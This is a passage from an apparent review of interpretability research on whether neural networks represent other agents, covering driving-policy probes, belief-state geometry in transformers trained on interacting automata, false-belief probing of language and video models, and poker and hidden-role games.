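Before collisions, the probes picked up a clear signal near the car only in the last second, which the researchers consider too late to avoid a crash. This fits the idea that the policies crash because they fail to anticipate other vehicles, but some of those vehicles may have moved in ways that nobody could have predicted earlier. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. The policies apparently rely on the presence of traffic in ways that have little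 to do with avoiding it.

To test how prediction errors affect planning, the researchers edited an early layer's activation for one other vehicle:

```
g' = g + (α / |S|) Σ_s w_s
```

Here g is the activation, w_s is the probe's direction for the chosen position at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the edit. They then used a probe on a later layer to see whether the car's own plan had changed. In some cases they moved the other vehicle into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction:

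| Model | Plan avoids the new conflict | Plan improves after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies humans | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

These results suggest that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan, so some planning errors come from prediction errors. The policy that copies humans changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15, so the influence depends on the manoeuvre. The researchers compared the corrections with random labels in only a few examples, so it is hard to tell how often an arbitrary edit would also have changed the plan. The plan was also decoded by a probe, so the test doesn't establish that the car would have driven differently. In some scenes, the decoded plan stayed close to the right path even though the predictions about other vehicles were wrong.

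## Transformers trained on the joint behaviour of interacting agents

The recurrent agents in Overcooked learned about a partner by cooking with it. A transformer can also learn about agents without interacting with them, by predicting everything they do. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from pairs and groups of simple automata that respond to each other. Because the researchers wrote the automata's rules, they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about each automaton at every step and compare the probe results with those beliefs.

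### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who knows these probabilities sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

Suppose a machine has two states. In state A it emits 0 with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.3. Otherwise it emits 1. After each token it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. An observer who starts out undecided between A and B and then sees a 0 updates as follows:

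```
weigh by the evidence:   A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45      B: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
rescale to sum to 1:     A: 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75    B: 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25
allow for a switch:      A: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65
                         B: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35
```

The first two lines are Bayes' rule, and the last step accounts for the machine's move. The next token will now be 0 with probability 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 0.69. The observer can forget the tokens after each update, because the belief contains everything they reveal about the future. The whole update fits in one formula:

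```
η' = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)
```

Here η is the row vector of beliefs, T(x) holds the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, and 1 is a column vector of ones that sums the entries.

A belief over n states can be described with n − 1 numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1. Two states therefore need one number, and three states need two, so every possible belief over three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle.

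### Beliefs in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a three-state model called Mess3. An ideal observer's possible beliefs about which state Mess3 is in can be plotted as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream reproduced this fractal, more clearly as training went on. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

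Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that Mess3's beliefs and next-token probabilities can each be calculated from the other by a linear map. A linear probe therefore can't be used to determine which of the two a network represents. Shai and colleagues had also used a second process, in which many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between true beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). However, they found the beliefs in this second process only by combining the activations of all layers.

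Balcells and colleagues then gave six open language models long prompts of tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four model families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the next-token probabilities could.

A probe may reach a high R² even if training contributed little. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on four-state models and recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93, depending on how clearly the tokens revealed the state. Probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and probes that received only the last four tokens did as well or better. The state in the four-state models changes often, so older tokens probably add little information. This result doesn't invalidate the Mess3 finding, where the fit improved during training.

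In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes, with nothing to mark the five parts. A joint belief over all combinations of hidden states would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the residual stream, and the main directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular. Results were similar for a network with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint belief.

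### Two agents in a loop

Independent processes don't influence each other, and agents do. Ehrlich and colleagues describe each agent as a transducer, which is an automaton with a memory that turns inputs into outputs. Its rule gives the probability of each output y and next memory state r', given the input x and current memory r:

```
T(y, r' | x, r)
```

A hidden Markov model is the special case in which the input never changes.

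Two transducers, T and U, form a loop when each one's output is the other's input. T receives x, emits y and updates its memory. U then receives y, emits the next x and updates its own memory. The transformer receives each pair (x, y) as one token, but not the contents of either memory, and learns to predict the next pair.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent. The probability of any combination of hidden states is then the probability of T's state times the probability of U's. This holds even though the agents constantly affect each other, because they do so only through messages that the observer sees. Once the observer knows x, T's reply is evidence about T's memory but gives no further information about U's.

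The starting condition matters. For example, two poker players can't both hold the same card, so beliefs about their hidden cards are linked from the deal.

When the observer predicts the pair (x, y), U has already chosen x but the observer hasn't seen it. The observer's belief about U therefore has to cover every combination of U's memory state and pending action.

Suppose T has three states, U has two, and U can take two actions. These are also the sizes in the main experiment. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and one number fewer is enough to describe a belief over them:

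```
joint:     3 × 2 × 2 − 1        = 11 dimensions
factored:  (3 − 1) + (2 × 2 − 1) =  5 dimensions
```

The factored version loses nothing, because multiplying the two separate beliefs gives back the joint one.

With more agents the gap grows quickly. Ehrlich and colleagues built a "telephone" game in which a central hub without memory passes each agent's output to the next agent in a ring. Each agent has three states and three actions, so a belief about one agent takes 9 − 1 = 8 dimensions:

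| Agents | Factored (8N) | Joint (9^N − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

### Reading the two beliefs

The main experiment used a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, trained on sequences of eight tokens. Agent T was a version of Mess3, and agent U was a two-state automaton called fractal2. Each agent had several sets of probabilities, and its input determined which set applied. By step 50,000 of training, linear probes on the final layer recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

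Part of that score does not depend on training the network. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the two automata's roles, probes on the untrained network already reached an R² of at least 0.83, because the history is only eight tokens long and even random layers preserve much of it. Training cut the probes' remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280, closing more than 97% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect fit.

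As controls, the researchers also fitted probes to beliefs from other sequences and to each sequence's own belief from two steps earlier. The probes for the current belief did better than both. These controls do not show whether the probe for the Mess3 agent decodes a belief or just the next-token probabilities, which may determine that belief here as they do in the original Mess3.

### Replacing one agent's belief

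To test whether the network's output depends on these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent and left the other alone, an operation they call belief patching. They first fitted a linear map that runs in the opposite direction from a probe and predicts the activation h from the two beliefs:

```
h ≈ c + E_T b_T + E_U b_U
```

They then took a belief b'_T from the same position in another sequence and added the difference:

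```
h' = h + E_T (b'_T − b_T)
```

An ideal observer with the new belief about T and the old belief about U would make a definite prediction, which the rules of the automata give exactly. The test compares the network's prediction with this target, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

```
gap closed = 1 − KL(edited, target) / KL(unedited, target)
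```

A score of 0 means the edit did nothing useful, and a score of 1 means the network predicts exactly what the ideal observer would. Belief patching closed about 98% of the gap for either agent. The researchers left out cases in which the old and new predictions were nearly identical, which made up between a fifth and a third of the total.

The new pair of beliefs often could not arise in any real sequence, and in those cases the network can't have memorised the right answer. The edits to impossible boards in Othello are similar in this respect. When Ehrlich and colleagues moved a belief only part of the way towards its replacement, the prediction also moved to about where it should, and the edit closed 81–99% of the gap at every step.

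However, the edit came after the last layer, at the last position in the sequence, so only the output stage followed it. The experiment shows that the output stage treats the two beliefs as separate quantities, but not that the network computes each new belief from the previous one as tokens arrive. Balcells and colleagues edited beliefs at many layers of their language models and found that edits in the final third worked best. After earlier edits, later layers tended to restore the original prediction, as in Othello-GPT.

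Ehrlich and colleagues report that fitting the map from beliefs to activations was crucial. Probes sometimes found weak directions that correlated with a belief but had little effect on the output. The best directions for reading a belief hardly overlapped with those for writing it (an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is consistent with Cao's explanation for the failed edits in the corridor experiment.

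The two agents' beliefs weren't fully separate in the activations either. The directions for writing one agent's belief overlapped with those for the other by 0.13 to 0.58. Removing the overlapping part took away 23–66% of each edit, but the edits still closed at least 89.5% of the gap in the loops where patching had worked.

Patching did not work everywhere. A third automaton, called sns, has two states and emits a 1 only when it resets to its first state. Loops that included it behaved differently:

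| Loop | Belief replaced | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| All loops without sns | Any agent | 96.5–99.6% |
| Mess3 as T, sns as U | Mess3 | 74% |
| Mess3 as T, sns as U | sns | 90% |
| sns as T, Mess3 as U | sns | 69% |
| sns as T, Mess3 as U | Mess3 | −41% |

In the last case, the edit moved the prediction further from the target. Removing the overlapping part raised the score only to 14%, so damage to the other agent's belief was only part of the problem. The overlap was no larger in these loops than in loops where the edit worked. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why the edit failed, so it is hard to predict which other agents would cause the same problem.

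### Adding agents

Ehrlich and colleagues used the telephone game to test whether the transformer's representation grows as slowly as the factored count predicts. They measured how many principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) account for 95% of the variation in the final layer, and did the same for the ideal observer's beliefs, written either separately or jointly. Even the joint beliefs vary mainly along a few directions, so they need far fewer components than the table of dimensions suggests.

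With three, four and five agents, the number of components the transformer used was within one of the number needed to represent the beliefs about each agent separately. Representing the joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components respectively, which is 2.5 to 11 times as many. With five agents of the fractal2 type, the transformer used even fewer dimensions than the count for separate beliefs, probably because the beliefs about such an agent fill only a small part of the space available to them.

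This is good evidence that the representation is factored, but weak evidence that the network would still use a factored representation if a joint one fit. A residual stream of 120 numbers cannot hold 728 dimensions, let alone 59,048. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried 60 and 240 numbers with three agents and got similar results, but 240 is still too few. Evidence that the network factors even when it has room for a joint representation comes mainly from the 2026 experiments with independent processes, where the larger network could have held all 242 joint dimensions.

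Counting components would also miss any features that the network stores in overlapping directions with little variation of their own.

### Hiding one side of the exchange

The observer's beliefs about the two agents stay independent only if the observer sees every message. Suppose U sent T either "left" or "right", with equal probability, and the observer missed it. If the message was "left", T is now in state 1 and U in state A. If it was "right", T is in state 2 and U in state B. Learning one agent's state would now reveal the other's. An observer that stored the two beliefs separately would give each of the four combinations of states a probability of 25%, although two of them are impossible.

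Removing information, which Ehrlich and colleagues call coarse-graining, can make prediction require a larger representation. They tested this on loops of two five-state agents with three actions each. Capturing 95% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs took 8 dimensions when both agents' actions were visible and about 22 when either agent's actions were hidden.

They drew five such loops at random and trained three transformers on each, one with both agents' actions and two with only one agent's. The averages at the 95% threshold were:

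| What the transformer saw | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Both agents' actions | 16 |
| Only U's actions | 28 |
| Only T's actions | 27 |

In all ten comparisons within the same loop, the transformer with the partial view needed between 2 and 21 more components than the one with the full view. Vocabulary size probably doesn't explain this, because the full-view transformers had nine tokens to represent instead of three, which should have raised their count if anything. At a threshold of 80%, however, there was no consistent difference. The full-view transformers also used twice as many dimensions as the ideal beliefs, so the count includes much that is unrelated to beliefs.

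This is a serious restriction for real data. A transcript of a negotiation leaves out the private calls each side made in between, and a game record leaves out what players whispered to their partners. A network trained on such records may do best with joint beliefs about the participants, which a researcher looking for a separate belief for each person could miss.

### Any process can be split into agents

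Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of output can be written as two agents in a loop. The proof starts from a basic rule of probability:

```
P(x, y | past) = P(y | past) × P(x | y, past)
```

The first factor is a rule for choosing y from everything that has happened so far, which an agent with enough memory can follow. The second is a rule for choosing x after seeing y, which another agent can follow. The argument works for any two streams, such as a daily record of temperature and rainfall, where one "agent" could choose the temperature and the other could then choose the rainfall.

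If a probe finds two separate beliefs inside a network, that doesn't by itself show that two real agents produced the data, because a single program that writes both columns of a table can always be described as two agents. When influence runs only one way, the data can rule out some divisions into agents, since an agent's outputs can't depend on inputs it hasn't received yet. *Beliefs in Feedback* finds no such test for systems where influence runs in a loop. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) develops a framework for breaking a large transducer into smaller ones, and here too the interesting question is when the smaller ones are simpler than the original.

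The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will be small. Each might have to remember the entire past, in which case the split would be no more compact than treating the data as a single process. The split becomes informative when it is much more compact, as it was in the telephone game. Even then, it supports only the claim that the data can be divided into two simple parts that exchange messages, a description that would also fit a thermostat and a room.

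A network may also tend to keep beliefs separate because of its architecture or training. In the 2026 experiments on independent processes, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which links the beliefs because the observer can't tell which tokens are genuine. The transformers' representations still moved to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this made their predictions worse, and expanded only later when the noise was high. A factored representation early in training is therefore weak evidence about the structure of the data.

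The same loop can also be split in four natural ways, depending on which agent goes first and which outputs are paired, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer favours. The split doesn't reveal an agent's inner workings, because infinitely many transducers produce the same behaviour. In their example, someone using a website's help window may be unable to tell whether a person, an AI or a table of stored answers is replying. In the experiments, the probes could target the right hidden states only because the researchers had written the automata.

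A model of an agent may also be valid only when the agent interacts with its usual partner. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) shows mathematically that models restricted to the interactions that occur in a loop are generally simpler, because they leave out how the agent would respond to anything else. A transformer that has seen T only with U could predict the pair perfectly without representing what T would do with a different partner. None of the belief-patching tests changes an agent's partner, although Matiisen and colleagues' experiments with "Sheldon" agents showed how much a new partner can matter.

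### From automata to text

The agents in these experiments are automata with two to five memory states and no goals or beliefs. The probes recover an ideal observer's beliefs about the automata's memory. This meets the definition of awareness of other agents in probing, since the memory is private information, but it is far from inferring what a person wants or knows.

Natural language also has many hidden variables at once, and nobody can write down the rules that govern them. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a hidden variable whose rules were known. Jerpelea generated ordinary text with the language model Gemma-2-2B while pushing its activations along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea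 then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text and probed it for the ideal observer's belief about which direction was active.

The probe on the best layer reached an R² of 0.49, far below the scores on toy data. It identified the active direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from detecting each direction's effect on the text, and only about 0.08 came from information about which direction was likely to follow. This 0.08 difference disappeared on the tokens before the first change of direction, where the ring structure gives no advantage.

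## What a character believes: stories and scenes read by language models

Characters in stories can have mistaken beliefs, unlike the automata in the feedback loops. Psychologists have long used stories about mistaken beliefs to study how people understand other minds. In a false-belief test, a character misses a change in the world, and the person taking the test says what the character now believes. Researchers have adapted this test to probe language models. The models read about agents or watch them on video but don't play against them, so these experiments don't show whether a model tracks an opponent's beliefs during a game.

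### One story, two labels

Many of the experiments use BigToM, a collection of short stories written to a template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The story ends by saying either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't. The researcher then adds a statement about the pitcher and gives it two labels, one for the reader's view and one for Noor's:

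| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

When Noor sees the swap, her beliefs match the truth, so a probe that only detects true statements would also score 100% on her beliefs. In the stories where she misses it, what she believes is always the opposite of the truth, so a truth probe with its answers reversed would score 100%. The test therefore needs both kinds of story. Over all four cases, a truth probe gets Noor's belief right exactly half the time.

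Noor believes a statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. No weighted sum of "true" and "saw" can compute her belief, for the same reason that a linear probe can't tell whether an Othello disc is black or white from "mine" and whose turn it is. A linear probe can therefore recover Noor's belief only if the activations already combine whether the statement is true with whether she saw the swap.

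### A probe on every attention head

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, were the first to probe language models this way. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat pairs of stories and statements, with no instructions, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Mistral has 1,024 heads. For each one, they trained a linear probe for the truth, another for the character's belief, and a four-way probe for both labels at once. These are the best heads in Mistral, averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

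| Probe | Chance | All stories | Character sees the change | Character misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Character's belief | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both labels at once | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Probes could decode the truth from many attention heads, but for most heads they did no better than chance on the character's belief. The 76.2% result matters most, because a truth probe would score close to zero on those stories.

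The four-way score is weaker evidence, even though it looks more impressive relative to chance. Each combination of the two labels corresponds to one combination of "true" and "saw", and a four-way linear probe can identify all four from those two facts. The probe could succeed even if nothing in the model represented what Noor believes, as long as the activations recorded whether the last sentence said she saw the swap.

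Zhu and colleagues treat the truth label as the model's own belief. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested that idea more fully by asking whether such representations are accurate, affect the output, are coherent and work across subjects. Large models did well on accuracy, and edits along the probe directions reliably changed their behavior, but coherence was only moderate.

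Mistral's own answers followed the truth rather than the character. Given a question with two options, it was right 95% of the time when the character saw the change and 33% when the character missed it. To see whether they could change this, Zhu and colleagues added a direction, usually taken from a probe, to the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They scaled it to how much each head's output normally varies along that direction. In the results below, "both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly:

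| Direction added | Mistral: sees | Mistral: misses | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: sees | DeepSeek: misses | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Character believes it | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| It is false | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Character believes it and it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

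The last direction, from the four-way probe, clearly improved Mistral's performance. In DeepSeek, it mostly moved answers towards the situation before the change, which helped when the character missed the change and hurt when the character saw it. DeepSeek got both answers right in a smaller share of scenarios than with a random direction.

The direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the truth overpowered it. Alternatively, since a character believes a false statement only after missing the change, the successful edit may work by strengthening the information that the character missed it, rather than by acting on a stored belief.

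### Triangles behind doors

A video can show what a character sees without putting it into words, as a written story must. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, built 1,296 short clips, each with a written description, of two coloured triangles in a small grid with three rooms. In a typical clip, the yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room. Yellow then goes into the green room and either leaves the door open or shuts it, and white moves to the purple room. Yellow should believe that white is in the purple room if the door was open, and in the red room if it was shut.

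The researchers tested several models that accept both video and text, and steered two of them with probe directions:

| Model | Door open | Door shut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2% | 42.8% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, steered | 63.8% | 51.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, steered | 60.4% | 97.4% | 31.2% |

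GPT-4o nearly always named the old room, whether or not yellow could see out, so it would pass a test made up only of false-belief cases. Mistral had the opposite bias on the written stories.

Li and colleagues designed their probes to separate perspective from belief. They tested belief using clips with the door open, comparing right and wrong statements about where yellow thinks white is. They tested perspective using clips with the door shut, comparing the full version with one masked to show only what yellow could see. From the middle layers on, probes on many attention heads could distinguish the examples.

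However, a probe could succeed in either comparison even if the model does not process the whole scene and infer that yellow is wrong. When the door is open, yellow's belief matches the truth, so a probe for the truth would be enough. When the door is shut, a probe could simply detect that part of the picture is missing.

The steering results are also hard to interpret. Before steering, LLaVA-Next-Video gave the same answer to both clips in almost every pair, so it rarely got both right. Independent guesses would get both right 25% of the time, so the rise to 22% could come largely from the model giving the same answer to both clips less often. The gain of 10.6 points with the door open is better evidence of improvement, since more random answers would have moved that score towards 50%. The figures for the steered Qwen2-VL are inconsistent. A model that is right on 60.4% of open-door clips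 and 97.4% of shut-door clips must get at least 57.8% of the pairs right, not 31.2%.

### First-person video

*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used real-life scenes instead of a grid. The scenes came from EgoToM, a set of first-person videos with multiple-choice questions about the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. In one clip the wearer is assembling a computer, and the right answer is that they believe it needs more components. The models received 24 frames and the question, with no description of the scene.

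One set of probes told normal videos from videos that the researchers had altered to mislead the model. Another told right answers from wrong ones for the same video. The researchers then trained small networks to shift the activations for wrong answers towards those for right ones, and combined this shift with one based on the altered videos. They calibrated the edit on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the belief questions changed as follows:

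| Model | No edit | Random edit | Edit | Reversed edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video, 7 billion parameters | 38.9% | 39.2% | 45.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 35.6% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 43.6% | 43.6% | 59.8% | 35.5% |

People scored about 72%. The random and reversed edits show that the direction matters, and the largest model improved substantially. LLaVA-Next-Video gained 6.4 points, or roughly 15 more right answers on about 235 test questions, and all of that gain came from the part of the edit based on right and wrong answers.

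These probes don't have separate labels for the truth and the wearer's belief. The computer in the example does need more parts, so a model could answer correctly from the computer's state alone. The study shows that edits can improve answers about people, but it provides little evidence that the models represent a person's view separately from their own.

### How a text model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a language model gets from a story to an answer about what a character believes. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes each container holds, the model should answer coffee for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle.

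The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It appears to answer the question about the cup like this:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry a marker of their order in the story. Bob and the bottle are "first", and Carla and the cup are "second".
2. By layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink carries the markers of its character and container, along with a marker of its own.
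3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their markers reach the last token. Attention uses them to find the matching drink and brings back that drink's marker, "second".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this marker to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. They tested the account by copying activations from one story into another. In the second story, Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. When they copied the activation at the last token from that story into the original one after layer 56, the answer became "tea", because the activation already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it, because the copied marker means "first" and the first drink in the original story is beer. Wording cues or general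 damage to the model would not easily explain this result.

When the text says that Carla can observe Bob, the model seems to perform another lookup between layers 24 and 31. The Prakash team is less certain about this step, but their evidence suggests that the model retrieves Bob's order marker, which lets it include his actions in what Carla knows.

If this account is right, the model stores who did what and works out a character's view when a question requires it, rather than keeping a separate picture of the world for each character. The same kind of lookup would also work for questions that don't involve minds.

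Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. The experiments used only stories whose questions the models answered correctly, so they don't explain the failures. The main stories test ignorance more than false belief, since a character who misses an action has no belief about it. With three characters, all three models could handle stories in which nobody sees anyone else, but none could reliably handle stories in which some characters observe others.

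### Wording, luck, prompts and new stories

Wording might explain some of the probe scores. In almost all the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the unseen change is harmful: tomatoes get crushed, flowers wilt, a coral reef is damaged. A statement that describes trouble is therefore usually true, and a classifier could often guess the truth label without reading the story. A linear classifier using word counts shouldn't predict the character's label as easily, because the same statement has opposite labels depending on what the character saw. But a classifier that combined the statement's tone with the words "does not see" could do well. A classifier trained on the text alone, like those Garg used for published probes, would show how much the wording matters.

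Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, tried to rule out accidental correlations in 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Shuffling the labels reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, but the probes kept most of their accuracy when given only a few principal components of the activations. These controls don't rule out wording cues, because a probe that relied entirely on wording would also fall to chance on shuffled labels.

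Wording also affects results on the video questions. In the EgoToM results Liu and colleagues compiled, the text model Llama-3.1-8B scored 40% on belief questions when given a full description of the video and 36% when given no context.

Picking the best head can also inflate the reported accuracy. If 1,024 heads carried no information and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 3.2 standard deviations above chance, or about 66% on 100 test cases. Li and colleagues used 37 of their 148 training and validation samples for validation. If each of the 37 supplied one case, the best of these uninformative heads would score about 76%.

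Zhu and colleagues addressed this by repeating their analysis over 100 random splits. They had first reported heads with more than 80% accuracy on the character's belief, but the best average across the splits was 78.3%, so some of the original score was probably luck. They also tested whether the ten best heads exceeded 75%, but corrected for only ten comparisons even though they had picked those heads from 1,024. The splits also reuse the same stories, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, 75% is a much stricter standard than chance, and all ten heads are in the same layer, which would be surprising if they had scored well only by luck. Bortoletto and colleagues avoided choosing among heads by probing the residual stream. They found that the truth became readable in the first layers and the character's belief in the middle ones, more accurately in larger models.

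But their probes were sensitive to the prompt. The researchers varied it by adding random tokens, specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, stating the character's initial belief, or adding an irrelevant statement. Even changes that kept the meaning intact could make the probes less accurate on the character's belief. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports similar sensitivity in probes for other facts and tentatively suggests that the most accurate probes rely on brittle features.

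The evidence on new kinds of story is mixed. Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found in BigToM to ToMi, a set of stories about people moving objects between containers. Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while with a random direction it was 63.3%. An edit that Liu and colleagues had learned from EgoToM raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the belief questions of another video benchmark from 47.0% to 64.3%. An edit learned on that benchmark raised it to 70.7%.

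Prakash and colleagues found a reason transfer might fail. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seemed to use the same lookups, in similar layers, on BigToM as on their own stories, but it stored the order markers in different directions. A probe trained on one set of stories could therefore miss the information in another, even if the model tracks beliefs the same way in both.

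## Poker and hidden-role games: what language models infer about other players

A poker player has to estimate what an opponent holds and then decide whether to bet, whereas a model reading a story only has to report what a character believes. Researchers can therefore compare what a network's activations reveal about another player with what the network does next. Hidden cards also limit how accurate a probe can be, because the bets only indicate that some cards are more likely than others.

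### A transformer trained on poker hands

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, applied the Othello and chess method to six-player Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. They could not find enough complete records of real games, so they simulated more than two million hands. Each simulated player estimated its chance of winning and bet according to a randomly chosen style, such as cautious or prone to bluffing. They then trained an 87-million-parameter transformer to fill in missing tokens in the records.

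Kamel and colleagues first probed for hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind, using data they had balanced so that common ranks did not dominate. A linear probe was about 80% accurate and a two-layer probe about 98%. Straights and flushes were too rare to test.

Hand rank follows from the cards in the record, so it resembles an Othello board more than a belief about an opponent. The two-layer probe may also do much of the work itself. Suppose the activations only record how many cards of each value the player can use. The probe can then compute two sums over the 13 card values:

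```
s1 = Σ ReLU(count − 1)      s2 = Σ ReLU(count − 2)
```

With no matching cards, both sums are 0. A pair gives 1 and 0, two pairs give 2 and 0, and three of a kind gives 2 and 1. So 26 hidden units are enough to tell these hands apart, and an attention head that averages over the right cards could supply the counts. The linear probe has no hidden units to compute these sums, so its 80% score is the more interesting result. But the paper reports no probe on the raw cards or on a random network, so it is unclear how much of either score comes from training.

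The second target was equity, a player's chance of winning the hand. Kamel and colleagues masked every private card except player one's and trained a two-layer probe to predict equity as estimated by simulations. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated estimates, accounting for about 35% of their variation. The signal was strongest in the first few layers. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep only what helps predict the next token.

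A simpler explanation is that the probe mostly reads the visible cards. Two aces are likely to win whoever else is playing, and the network is given those cards from the start. To infer anything about opponents, it would have to use their bets, for example by lowering its estimate of winning after a cautious player raises. If the simulations dealt the hidden cards at random, regardless of the betting, the label contains no such inference. A baseline given only the visible cards and the number of players would show whether these fully account for the probe's accuracy.

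The result also fits poorly with the paper's theory. An appendix proves that an ideal observer's prediction of any future event is a weighted sum of its beliefs about the hidden state. Winning the hand is such an event, so if the residual stream held those beliefs in linear form, a linear probe should recover equity. But the reported equity probe is nonlinear, and no edits were made to test whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

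### Three games with something to infer

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) instead studied general language models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) playing three games.

In the repeated game, two players choose A or B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. The prompt lists all the moves so far and the payoffs, which are random numbers from 0 to 10. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that is not in the prompt. In some versions, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent without identifying which one the model faces.

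The poker game is an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, a simple game that theorists use. Three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card still in play wins. Each model has to estimate the other players' cards from their bets.

The Chameleon is a word game for four players, who all see a list of 16 possible words. Three of them also learn which word is secret, but the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is voted out can still win by guessing the secret word, so the other players must use their clues to show each other that they know the word without revealing it.

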